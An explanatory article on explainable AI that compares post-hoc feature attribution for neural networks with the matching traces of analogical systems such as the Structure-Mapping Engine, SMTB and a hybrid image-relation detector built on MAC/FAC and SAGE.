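# Explaining Decisions by Analogical Matching and by Feature Attribution (SHAP, LIME and Gradient Methods)

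## What explanation by matching and explanation by attribution each claim

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to show people why a computer system produced its output. Some systems decide by analogy, comparing a new case with stored cases or with learned reference points called prototypes, and acting on the best match. Such a system can keep a matching trace, a record of which parts of the new case it paired with which parts of the stored one, together with the scores that decided the outcome. Neural networks keep no such readable record, so people usually explain a network's decisions afterwards by feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its share in one prediction. The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and a family based on gradients (the rates at which the output changes as each input changes).

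### Why a network's weights do not read as reasons

A neural network takes in a list of numbers (for a loan application, these might be income, debts and months in the current job) and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The last layer produces the output, here a score for approval. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the network as a cascade of affine linear maps (multiply, then add a constant) and non-linear maps on vectors. Engineers fix the form of these maps, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. So people specify how the network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

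Anyone who has the file can look up every weight, but this helps very little. As OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains, the largest networks have billions of weights, each neuron (one of the numbers a layer computes) connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to do several jobs at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so the features overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as any one input contains only a few of them. The weights and neuron values together describe the calculation completely, but not in terms that a loan officer would recognise.

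### One refusal, explained twice

Suppose a bank uses a matching system to decide on loans, and the system refuses an application. Its explanation says that the loan was refused because the application matches an earlier case that ended in default, and lists the respects in which the two match. The earlier case is the base of the analogy, the new application is the target, and each listed match is one correspondence.

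| Base (stored case) | Target (new case) |
|---|---|
| the earlier borrower | the applicant |
| a car loan | a credit-card balance |
| a job begun two months before | a job begun three months before |
| borrowed to repay the car loan | is borrowing to repay the card |

The trace also holds two scores: 0.82 for this match and 0.64 for the runner-up, a borrower who repaid. All of this is a claim about what happened during the run, and someone can check it by deleting the stored case and running the program again. The runner-up should then win and the loan should go through. The trace does not cover encoding, the step that turned raw bank records into descriptions such as "is borrowing to repay the card". If that step went wrong, the trace is an accurate record of a match between bad descriptions. The table also doesn't show whether a higher income would have helped the applicant. Finding out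 requires changing the description and running the match again.

Now suppose that a neural network made the decision. It gives a typical applicant a score of 0.8 and this one 0.2, and the bank lends at 0.6 or above, so the application is refused. The explanation is that income contributed -0.3 and debts contributed -0.3, which together account for the whole drop from 0.8 to 0.2. These contributions are relative to a baseline, the reference input that stands for features being absent, which here is the typical applicant. The network itself may never have computed a -0.3, because a separate procedure calculates the contributions, typically by feeding the network altered inputs or by taking gradients.

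Two different networks could produce those figures. The first subtracts 0.3 for a low income and 0.3 for high debts. The second subtracts 0.6, but only when low income and high debts occur together. A method that divides a joint effect evenly will attribute -0.3 to each feature in both networks. If the applicant had a typical income and the same debts, the first network's score would rise to 0.5, which is still a refusal, while the second's would rise to 0.8, and the applicant would get the loan. The attributions add up correctly in both cases, but a reader who takes "-0.3" to mean that a typical income would raise the score by 0.3 will be right only about the first network.

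### Faithful, understandable, useful

An explanation needs separate tests for whether it is true of the system, whether a person can understand it, and whether it helps that person do something. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that research on language systems often conflates these questions. They use "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning and "plausibility" for how convincing it is to people. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation of it. If the judge believes that the explanation shows how the model reasoned, it may be worse than no explanation.

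It is possible to make faithfulness fairly precise. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an attribution faithful with respect to a model, a set of interventions and a tolerance ξ if it meets two conditions. The first is agreement: for every intervention in the set,

|observed change in output − change implied by the attribution| ≤ ξ.

The second is validity, which requires that the interventions produce inputs of a kind the model was trained to handle. Otherwise the output reflects the model's extrapolation to unfamiliar inputs. A loan applicant with no income and a large mortgage might be such an input. In the network that penalises low income and high debts only in combination, resetting both features to the baseline raises the score by 0.6, as the attribution implies. Resetting income alone also raises it by 0.6, but the attribution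 implies 0.3. The same explanation of the same decision is therefore faithful for one intervention and, unless the tolerance is very loose, unfaithful for another. A claim that a method is faithful is incomplete unless it specifies the interventions and the tolerance.

Researchers use several proxies for faithfulness. They randomise the model's weights to see whether the explanation changes, delete the features with the highest scores to see how the output changes, or retrain the model without those features. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, point out that one method can pass some of these tests and fail others. Results also vary across tasks and models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats the validation of faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi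 and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful, because any explanation short of the model itself loses information and a determined critic can therefore always find a counterexample.

They also hold that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was true of the model would not have needed the explanation. But only people can show understanding. In one test, forward simulation, they are given an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. The test is imperfect, since a wrong prediction may come from an unfaithful explanation or from a reader who misread a faithful one, but it is still much better than asking people whether they feel they understand. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations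 raised 28 people's confidence in their predictions from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.634.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users trust the highlights that look better, so they follow the model when it is right and do better at their task, but they don't learn which words the model used. An explanation can also be true of the model but useless to the person who receives it, such as "the decision would have been different if you were younger", which Moshkovitz and colleagues mention.

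### Interpretable by design, or explained afterwards

A post-hoc explanation comes from a procedure separate from the model. An alternative is to build a model whose own workings people can follow. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) offer a test for telling the two apart in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. In the second kind, the parts that explain the output must also be part of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. The matching system in the loan example passes this test because removing the stored case changes the decision. The attribution report fails it, since deleting "-0.3" from the report changes nothing in the network.

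The same test separates a system that decides by analogy from an analogy that someone writes afterwards to help a layperson. *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability* (He, Balayn and colleagues, 2024) studies the second kind. In one of its examples, a model finds prostate cancer based on "cribriform and fused glands" in a tissue sample, and the explanation adds that this is like recognising a unicorn by its horn. For the study's own collection, 100 crowd workers used templates to write 600 such analogies for image-classification tasks. The analogies may or may not help a patient (in the team's later experiment with 280 laypeople, they did not lead people to rely on the AI more appropriately), but the model made its diagnosis without the unicorn comparison, and only a system that decides by matching leaves a matching trace.

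*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for models that are interpretable by design. It argues that a separate explanation cannot be completely faithful, because if it were, it would equal the original model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the reader does not know when. Even an explanation that closely matches the model's outputs may compute them differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a fitted model can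 use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS does not use race.

The argument about perfect fidelity shows only that a post-hoc explanation must leave something out, and a statement can leave things out and still be true. "Resetting income alone would have raised the score by 0.6" describes a tiny part of the second loan network's behavior, but it is exactly right. The COMPAS example is stronger because nobody outside the company can see whether COMPAS uses race, and a fitted model that reproduces its scores does not establish whether COMPAS does.

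Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. For example, a model of three rules that use only age and number of past crimes predicts re-arrest as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Reasoning from cases is among the interpretable forms that Rudin recommends for complex domains. An old, simple version for tabular data predicts from the most similar stored examples. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) likens this to medicine and law, where practitioners check a decision against past cases.

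Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it by the same standards as any post-hoc method. For example, attention, the mechanism by which many language models weight the words of their input, was once considered inherently interpretable, but later work cast doubt on whether those weights are faithful explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but acknowledge that no interpretable design is known for many modern models, including large language models.

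That limit has begun to move. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters in which a layer of labelled concepts sits just before the output, so that each output score splits exactly into contributions from concepts plus a remainder. The model scores within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times more computing power. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the entire model, and the part below the concept layer is still an ordinary opaque network. OpenAI instead forced most of a network's weights to zero, which let researchers trace, for example, the few connections that decide whether a line of code needs a single or a double closing quote. Those networks are far smaller than leading models, and *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*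 reports that scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable remains hard. Gao and colleagues found that researchers had tried most interpretable designs for language models only at small or moderate scale.

### What people use

Most people who work with neural networks still take explanation to mean post-hoc explanation, usually attribution. In a position paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, Moshkovitz and colleagues report a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods in a recent project. Of these, 70.6% had used feature attribution, across 16 techniques. Ease of implementation or good documentation guided the choice for 52.9%, and rigorous research backing for 29.4%. When asked how they had checked that the explanations were correct, 23.5% said they had not checked or had assumed correctness because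 the explanations fitted their expectations. Even so, about three quarters found the methods moderately or significantly helpful.

The 23.5% is eight of 34 people, and even a random sample of that size would be compatible with anything from roughly 12% to 40%. This sample was not random. About 70% of the respondents worked in academia, and the team concedes that people who like explanations may have been more willing to respond. The 34 also exclude nine respondents who had used only interpretable models, and including them lowers the share for attribution to 55.8%. None of those nine had used a quantitative measure of correctness. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider this natural because they regard such models as faithful by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg want people to test that assumption.

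The team also surveyed 617 papers on explainability from three large machine-learning conferences. Of these, 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a study with users. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the papers by what they claimed to do, without judging how well they did it. The researchers answered 25 of the same questions by hand and agreed with the model on 88%, so a figure as low as 11% could be quite inaccurate. The survey also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

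A much larger count supports the same conclusion. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They could confirm a test with people in 128 of them, or 0.7%. They identified these tests by keywords in titles and abstracts, so they must have missed some, but they note that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%.

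## The Structure-Mapping Engine: a complete record of one match

The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), a program researchers have used since 1986, produces matching traces like the one in the loan example. It implements structure-mapping theory, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner published in 1983 to explain how people understand analogies. According to this theory, an analogy maps a system of relations from the base to the target. Objects correspond because they play the same role in those relations, whether or not they look alike.

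*The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) illustrates the program, SME, with an analogy that explains heat flow by water flow. The example is small enough to follow from start to finish. SME starts after a person or another program has chosen the two cases and written them out.

### Two situations written as facts

In the base, water flows through a pipe from a beaker to a vial because the pressure in the beaker is greater. In the target, heat flows along a metal bar from hot coffee to an ice cube.

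| Water flow (base) | Heat flow (target) |
|---|---|
| FLOW(beaker, vial, water, pipe) | FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar) |
| GREATER(PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial)) | GREATER(TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube)) |
| GREATER(DIAMETER(beaker), DIAMETER(vial)) | |
| CAUSE(GREATER(PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial)), FLOW(beaker, vial, water, pipe)) | |
| LIQUID(water) | LIQUID(coffee) |
| FLAT-TOP(water) | FLAT-TOP(coffee) |

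LIQUID and FLAT-TOP are attributes, which describe one thing. FLOW, GREATER and CAUSE are relations, which connect two or more things. PRESSURE, DIAMETER and TEMPERATURE are functions, which pick out a quantity of an object. A fact's arguments can themselves be facts, as both arguments of CAUSE are. An object has order 0, and anything else has an order one higher than the highest order among its arguments. So PRESSURE(beaker) has order 1, the GREATER facts have order 2 and the CAUSE fact has order 3.

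SME has no built-in physics, and it treats CAUSE only as a label with two slots. The heat description has no CAUSE fact. It represents a learner who knows that the coffee is hotter and that heat flows, but not that the temperature difference causes the flow.

### Stage one: every local pairing

SME first pairs items that might correspond, without checking whether these pairings, called match hypotheses, are compatible. The pairings follow a rule called tiered identicality. By default, relations and attributes can pair only if they have the same name, but functions with different names can pair if a larger match requires it. Both GREATER facts about water therefore pair with the single GREATER fact about heat.

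When SME pairs two facts, it also pairs their arguments, slot by slot. The GREATER facts pair PRESSURE(beaker) with TEMPERATURE(coffee), and so beaker with coffee. The FLOW facts pair water with heat and pipe with bar, but the LIQUID facts pair water with coffee. SME doesn't pair beaker with heat, because no two matched facts have them in the same slot. The CAUSE fact has no partner.

This produces 14 match hypotheses, some of which contradict each other. Water and the temperature of the coffee each have two partners. A modeller can also relax tiered identicality so that different relations pair if they share a close parent concept. Gentner and Forbus (2025) give the example of "Fido raced around after Fluffy" and "Mary repeatedly texted Fred", which match if both count as pursuing.

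### Stage two: consistent kernels, and their scores

SME then applies two constraints to the pairings. Parallel connectivity requires that if two facts correspond, their arguments correspond too, so SME discards any pairing of facts whose arguments cannot all be paired. One-to-one correspondence requires that each item have at most one partner. For each match hypothesis, SME lists the others that cannot appear alongside it, including those that conflict with its arguments. For instance, pairing FLOW with FLOW requires pairing water with heat, which rules out pairing water with coffee and therefore LIQUID with LIQUID.

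The engine groups the remaining pairings into kernels. A kernel is a consistent pairing with no usable pairing above it, together with all the pairings beneath it. The example has five kernels, one each for pressure, diameter, flow and the two attributes. The pressure kernel contains the GREATER pair, the two PRESSURE–TEMPERATURE pairs, and the object pairs beaker–coffee and vial–ice cube.

The scores implement systematicity, the preference for matching connected systems of relations, especially systems that a higher-order relation such as CAUSE holds together. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, in *The SME algorithm, version 4*, give the current rule. A pairing starts with 0.0005 if it joins two objects or two items with the same name, and with 0.0002 otherwise. It then receives a share from whatever lies directly above it:

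score = starting score + 8 × (sum of the scores of the pairings directly above).

The GREATER pair in the pressure kernel has nothing above it, so its score is 0.0005. PRESSURE(beaker) with TEMPERATURE(coffee) gets 0.0002 + 8 × 0.0005 = 0.0042. Beaker with coffee lies beneath both that pairing and the FLOW pair, so it gets 0.0005 + 8 × (0.0042 + 0.0005) = 0.0381. Beaker with coffee also lies beneath DIAMETER(beaker) with TEMPERATURE(coffee), but SME counts only one of the two function pairings because they contradict each other. Its final score is 76 times its starting value, although a beaker and coffee have little in common. The score of a kernel is the sum of the scores in it.

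### Stage three: merging, and the new inference

SME builds a complete mapping by merging kernels, starting with those that belong to the same top-level fact in the base. The pressure and flow kernels both lie inside the CAUSE fact, so SME merges them. It then takes the highest-scoring result and adds whatever else is consistent with it, in order of score. Here nothing else fits. This procedure is greedy, meaning it never revises a choice. The 1989 program tried every combination, which can take far too long for large cases. *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling* (Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) reports that the greedy procedure found the same best mapping in 52 of 56 test analogies.

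The 1989 program also used different constants. A pairing passed 80% of its score down, and no single score could exceed 1. On that scale, the example gave three mappings:

| Mapping | Correspondences | Score | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | GREATER pair, both PRESSURE–TEMPERATURE pairs, FLOW pair, beaker–coffee, vial–ice cube, water–heat, pipe–bar | 5.99 | temperature difference causes heat flow |
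| Diameter | GREATER pair, both DIAMETER–TEMPERATURE pairs, beaker–coffee, vial–ice cube | 3.94 | none |
| Liquid | LIQUID pair, FLAT-TOP pair, water–coffee | 2.44 | none |

The inference comes from the part of the base that the mapping leaves over. SME looks for top-level base facts that have no partner themselves but contain parts that do. The CAUSE fact qualifies, since both its arguments are in the pressure mapping. SME copies it into the target and swaps each part for its counterpart:

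CAUSE(GREATER(TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube)), FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar)).

In *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, Donvito and Lieto (2026) regard this step as what separates analogy from mere comparison. But the result is only a guess, which is why it is called a candidate inference. The default rule in version 4 is looser than the 1989 rule. It requires only that a base fact share an object with the mapping, so the same mapping also yields LIQUID(heat) and FLAT-TOP(heat). SME gives each inference two further scores, one for how much of the mapping supports it and one for how far it goes beyond the mapping. Other programs have to check whether the inference is true.

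### What the trace contains

The trace of this match consists of the correspondences, the scores, the inferences and the rejected alternatives, which include the losing mappings and the individual pairings that conflicted with the winning mapping. Version 4 outputs at most three mappings by default and drops any that score less than 80% of the best, but it keeps the kernels, from which it can rebuild the mappings. The 1989 version also recorded which rules had contributed to each score. Recording this took 70% to 80% of its processing time, and Falkenhainer and colleagues note that users who don't need the detailed justifications can do without it.

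These records are faithful in a strong sense because the program's later steps operate on them. The merging step uses the lists of conflicts and the kernel scores. Version 4 also lets another program forbid a pairing and repeat only the merge. Forbidding the pairing of water with heat, for example, removes the entire flow kernel. The trace therefore passes the test from Gao and colleagues that changing the parts of an explanation should change the output.

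However, the trace starts from facts that someone had to write. Structure-mapping researchers worry that a modeller may choose descriptions, often unknowingly, that make the program give the desired result. Forbus and colleagues call this risk tailorability. Even small choices of notation can change the match. RED(block) and =(COLOR(block), RED) are logically equivalent, but SME treats the first as an attribute and the second as a relation, so they match different things. Forbus and colleagues' main remedy is to use descriptions produced by other programs or by people outside the laboratory.

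### A record of steps, and the fact that was decisive

Suppose someone reads the trace to find out why pressure, rather than diameter, was matched with temperature. The pressure mapping scored 5.99 and the diameter mapping 3.94. The difference of 2.05 comes entirely from three correspondences that the diameter mapping lacks: FLOW with FLOW (0.79), water with heat (0.63) and pipe with bar (0.63). The reader would naturally conclude that the flow of water and the flow of heat decided the match.

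But the flow kernel is equally consistent with the diameter kernel. If SME had merged those two, the diameter mapping would also have scored 5.99. SME merged the flow kernel with the pressure kernel because the CAUSE fact in the base contains both the pressure difference and the flow. That fact has no partner in the target, so it adds nothing to any score and appears in the output only as an inference. Falkenhainer and colleagues don't report what happens without it, but their rules imply that if the CAUSE fact is missing from the water description, the pressure and diameter mappings tie at 5.99 and neither produces an inference.

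Someone who knew the algorithm well could work this out from the trace, but the trace only records what the program did. Calling a fact decisive is a claim about what the program would have done without it. As in the loan example, checking that claim means deleting the fact and rerunning the match, which is the kind of perturbation test that LIME and similar methods apply to neural networks. SME cannot withdraw a fact from a finished match, so each deletion requires a new run.

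Falkenhainer and colleagues describe one such deletion, in which FLOW is missing from the heat description. The pressure mapping then yields a larger inference, that something flows from the coffee to the ice cube because of the temperature difference. SME has to create placeholders for the thing that flows and the thing it flows through, because only the FLOW pair had linked water to heat and pipe to bar.

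Anyone can run these tests, because Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues published the source code and a large collection of recorded matches in *Structure-Mapping Engine, Version 4*. The tests also run quickly. In *SMTB*, Weitekamp and MacLellan (2026) ran SME on 5,845 pairs of descriptions from that collection in 71 seconds, or about 12 milliseconds per pair. SME accepts descriptions of any length, so a fact can be left out without choosing a stand-in value for it.

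The deletion test can't always isolate the effect of one fact, because facts nest. Deleting FLOW from the water description also deletes the CAUSE fact that contains it. If either of two facts would have been enough, deleting one changes nothing, so the tester has to delete both together. A description with 129 expressions allows 129 single deletions but 8,256 deletions of pairs. The answer also depends on which mappings are compared. The CAUSE fact is decisive for pressure over diameter, but not for pressure over the liquid mapping, which loses by 5.99 to 2.44 with or without it.

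### Why depth should count

The trace shows that beaker–coffee got a high score because of the structure above it. The trace doesn't include the reasons why such structure should raise a score, which come mostly from psychology. Falkenhainer and colleagues cite experiments in which adults judged analogies as sounder when base and target shared a connected system of relations. In another study, eight-year-olds, but not five-year-olds, did better at difficult mappings when the base had such a system. Gentner and her colleagues also argue that connected systems are the ones that support new inferences, as the CAUSE fact does here.

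That is decent evidence that SME resembles people, but much weaker evidence that deep matches are the right ones to act on. A bank that refused a loan because of a deep match with an earlier default would need to show that such matches predict defaults, and it could not show this from any trace.

Weitekamp and MacLellan, at Georgia Tech, question the preference for depth. They argue that order is often an accident of notation. Father(fred, pops) has the same order as Parent(fred, pops), even though the first follows from the second and the fact that pops is a man. And when descriptions contain no nested facts, as is usual in automated planning, every kernel is a single pair of facts, and the scores give SME little guidance. They think it should be enough for facts to share objects or contain one another, with no extra credit for depth.

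### An accurate trace of a poor match

In September 2026 they published an alternative, Structure-Mapping with Tight Bounds (SMTB), which builds a mapping one correspondence at a time instead of merging kernels. At each step it estimates the most that each possible correspondence could still add to the total, given that some matches exclude others, and picks the best.

On the 5,845 pairs, SMTB took 8.5 seconds in the setting most like SME's, while SME took 71 seconds. Part of that gap may be because SMTB runs in C++ and SME in Lisp. The comparison of quality is more informative, because Weitekamp and MacLellan checked that both programs started from identical match hypotheses. For descriptions with fewer than 64 entities (a count that here includes facts), the two did about equally well. For those with more than 128, SMTB's mappings scored 1.8 times as high as SME's on SMTB's measure and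 1.52 times as high on SME's measure.

SMTB still scored 10% to 16% higher overall on SME's measure, depending on its settings, after Weitekamp and MacLellan removed the correspondences that break SME's rules. Nearly all of the gain came from 1,137 comparisons of physics problems, where SMTB scored 34% to 42% higher. On the much smaller geometric puzzles that make up most of the collection, it scored 1% to 3% lower.

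So in large cases, SME often misses mappings that are better by its own standard. The 52 successes out of 56 came from an earlier and smaller test. The greedy merge is a likely reason for the misses, since Forbus and colleagues had warned that it can fail when many large kernels conflict. The trace doesn't show when this happens, because even its rejected alternatives include only mappings that SME built. Their scores are correct, and the top mapping is the best of those built.

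A different failure comes from the rules themselves. Weitekamp and MacLellan use structure-mapping to simulate students who learn algebra from worked solutions, by comparing each line with the next. Take these two lines:

4x + 1 = 3²

4x + 1 = 9

A person sees at once that the left side has stayed the same and that 3² has become 9. In SME's notation, each line is an EQUAL fact with two arguments. The left arguments match perfectly. The right argument is a power containing 3 and 2 in the base equation, and the single number 9 in the target. The 3 and the 2 have no partners, so the power can't pair with 9. Parallel connectivity then prevents EQUAL from pairing with EQUAL. SME keeps the match between the two copies of 4x + 1 and drops everything else, including the information that the two right sides occupy the same place. SMTB pairs EQUAL with EQUAL and 3² with 9.

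Weitekamp and MacLellan maintain that such pairings conflict only with how SME builds kernels, not with parallel connectivity itself. This is hard to reconcile with the usual definition, under which the arguments of corresponding facts must also correspond. The strict rule ensures that the match always determines what SME should substitute when it carries an inference over, but it gives the wrong result for comparing lines of algebra.

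The trace of this match would be faithful, even though the match is poor. It would show that SME considered pairing the EQUAL facts and rejected the pairing because their arguments did not all match. This would help a person see what went wrong, since the rejected pairing points to the rule responsible.

### How readable the trace is

Gentner and Forbus claim that learning by analogy produces models that are "inspectable" and "easily understood", unlike the opaque representations inside deep learning systems. The water and heat example supports both claims, because anyone can open the record and a patient reader can understand all 14 match hypotheses in a few minutes.

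Larger cases can still be inspected but are much harder to understand. The physics problems in Forbus and colleagues' collection average 32 entities and 129 expressions, and the largest has 431 expressions. Two cases of average size allow about 17,700 pairings, of which SME typically forms around 2%, leaving roughly 350 match hypotheses to read. The final mapping is shorter, but in the thermodynamics problems it still has about 70 correspondences. Gentner and Forbus report no test of whether people can follow a record that long.

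Sketch worksheets, the most widely used application of SME, avoid the problem by showing people very little of the trace. Instructors have used them in geoscience and other courses. A student draws an answer, and SME matches it with the instructor's drawing. The software then picks out differences between corresponding parts and displays advice that the instructor wrote in advance for those differences.

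## An image system that joins neural detectors to analogical matching

In the water and heat example, someone typed in the facts. *Visual Relation Detection Using Hybrid Analogical Learning* (Chen and Forbus, 2021) describes a system that produces its facts from photographs, then uses SME to decide what the photographs show. Its task is to find the objects in a photograph and name the relation between each pair, as in "person wears jeans" or "sky above building".

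Neural networks find the objects in an image, and a program called CogSketch turns their output into facts. A learning program, SAGE, has already merged training examples into generalizations. A retrieval program, MAC/FAC, finds the stored item that best matches the new facts, and the system gives that item's relation as its answer. SME does the detailed matching in both SAGE and MAC/FAC.

### From pixels to facts

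Given a photograph of a person in jeans, a neural network called Faster-RCNN draws a rectangle, or bounding box, around each object it finds and gives the box a label and a confidence score. The system drops boxes with low scores. Another network, Mask-RCNN, traces outlines. The system matches an outline to an object if the area shared by the outline's own bounding box and the object's box exceeds 70% of the area they cover together. If no outline matches, the system uses the object's box as its outline.

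Forbus's group built CogSketch to interpret sketches in which a person draws objects and labels them. Here the networks take that person's place. CogSketch treats each outline as if someone had drawn it, looks up the label in a large knowledge base, and describes the pair of objects in a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the person's box measures 200 by 600 pixels and the jeans' box 160 by 300, and the jeans' box sticks out slightly at one side. The facts would include these:

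| Fact | Origin |
|---|---|
| isa(object-1, Person) | label from Faster-RCNN |
| isa(object-2, Jeans) | label from Faster-RCNN |
| areaLarge(object-1) | the larger of the two boxes |
| areaSmall(object-2) | this box has 40% of the larger one's area |
| PO(object-1, object-2) | the boxes partly overlap |
| centerAbove(object-1, object-2) | positions of the boxes' centres |
| highRectangularity(segment-3) | outline of one part of an object |

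The larger box always counts as areaLarge. The smaller one is areaTiny below a quarter of the larger one's area, areaSmall up to half, areaMedium up to three quarters, and areaLarge above that. A quarter of the person's box is 30,000 pixels, so a box of 29,900 pixels would be areaTiny and one of 30,100 would be areaSmall. For shape, CogSketch splits each outline at its concave points and describes the pieces by their curvature, concavity, rectangularity and nearest simple shape. Anyone with the boxes and outlines can check these facts by measuring.

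### MAC/FAC: a cheap filter, then a structural match

MAC/FAC stands for "many are called but few are chosen". Running SME against every stored case would be slow, so the MAC stage makes a faster comparison. It reduces each case to a content vector, a list of how many times each predicate (areaSmall, centerAbove and so on) occurs. It then multiplies the new case's counts by the stored case's counts, predicate by predicate, and adds the products. This sum, the dot product, roughly estimates the score SME would give. In the image system, the five cases with the highest dot products go on to the FAC stage, which runs SME on each and returns the most similar.

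Among the size and position facts in the table, the new case has one each of areaLarge, areaSmall, PO and centerAbove. If only these facts are counted, a stored case of a person wearing shorts, which has the same four, scores 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. A person riding a horse could also score 4, because the boxes overlap, the rider's centre is above the horse's, and the rider's box is the small one. The scores are the same because the counts leave out which object each fact describes. SME can distinguish the cases because it requires one-to-one correspondences. Matching the centerAbove facts pairs the person in jeans with the rider, but matching the areaLarge facts pairs the same person with the horse, so SME can't include both matches.

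The design comes from psychology. In *MAC/FAC*, Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994) wanted to explain why people judge analogies by their structure but retrieve memories mostly by surface resemblance. In one experiment, people heard a story and then tried to solve an analogous problem. About 30% succeeded, but 80% to 90% did when the experimenters told them to think about the story. In another, people read a set of stories, then read new ones a week later and wrote down any of the earlier stories that came to mind. They most easily recalled stories with similar surface details, but then rated those same matches as unsound.

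MAC can discard a case that SME would have ranked first, which is a drawback in a program that has to give the right answer. The trace has correspondences only for the cases that reached FAC. For every other case it has only a dot product, which doesn't show how the two cases would have lined up.

### SAGE: generalizations with probabilities

SAGE, the Sequential Analogical Generalization Engine, keeps a pool of examples and generalizations for each concept, which here is a relation. When a training example of "wears" arrives, MAC/FAC finds the most similar item in the "wears" pool. If the similarity is below a threshold (0.8 in this system), SAGE stores the example as an outlier. Otherwise, it merges the example with that item.

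Suppose the pool holds one example, a person wearing jeans, and the new example is a person wearing shorts. SAGE replaces the two people with a placeholder for the wearer and the two garments with a placeholder for the thing worn. It keeps all the facts from both examples. Facts that matched, such as areaSmall for the garment, get a probability of 1.0. Facts that appeared in only one example, here that the garment is jeans and that it is shorts, each get 0.5.

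Each later example that joins the generalization updates these probabilities, so each is the share of merged examples that contained the fact. SAGE eventually deletes facts whose probability falls below 0.2. For example, if four more people in jeans join, the probability of shorts falls to one in six, or 0.17, and SAGE eventually drops shorts from the description. One pool can hold several generalizations, so "wears" can have one for trousers and another for hats.

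To classify a new pair, the system runs MAC/FAC twice. The first run leaves out the shape facts and searches the pools of all 70 relations. The second run adds the shape facts and searches only the pools of the relations that the five best retrievals came from. The relation with the best match in the second run becomes the answer.

### The explanation for "wears"

Chen and Forbus show the largest generalization from two of the pools. The generalization for "wears" has a person and a lower-body garment, such as pants, jeans or shorts. The person is large, the garment is small, and their boxes overlap. In the generalization for "above", the centre of one object is above the centre of the other with probability 1.0. The upper object is often the sky, which is large, and the lower one is a tiny building, tree or mountain.

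These descriptions are easy to read, and they show a weakness in the vocabulary, which cannot express that wearing something means having it on one's body. A person carrying jeans over one arm could produce much the same labels, sizes and overlap as a person wearing them. The "above" generalization depends heavily on skies, which reflects what people photograph more than what "above" means. Chen and Forbus suggest that the generalizations may reveal bias in a dataset and that trainers could correct them by editing facts by hand, but the 2021 paper does not try this.

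However, a generalization describes what the system has learned about a relation, so explaining a decision about one photograph requires the match for that photograph. The probabilities also don't measure how much each fact contributed to the decision. "One object is a person" may have a probability near 1.0 in the pool for "wears", but if it is just as common in the pool for "rides", it doesn't explain why the system chose "wears". As with the CAUSE fact in the water example, finding the decisive facts requires removing facts and running the retrieval again.

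Chen and Forbus support their claim of strong explainability by inspecting these two generalizations. They report no test of whether readers understand the generalizations or can predict the system's answers from them. A later paper, *Hybrid primal sketch* (Forbus, Chen and colleagues, 2025), cites sketch worksheets as evidence that CogSketch's descriptions make sense to people. That evidence is indirect, since the worksheets show students almost none of the trace.

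### How accurate the system is

The test used a standard collection of 5,000 photographs with 100 kinds of object, 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. The main measure, recall at 50, is the percentage of the true relations that appear among a system's 50 most confident answers for an image. Chen and Forbus compared their system with neural networks from 2016 to 2019, under two conditions:

| Condition | Analogical system | Neural systems |
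|---|---|---|
| Correct objects supplied | 52.38 | 44.76 to 56.65 |
| Raw images | 16.12 | 14.07 to 26.98 |

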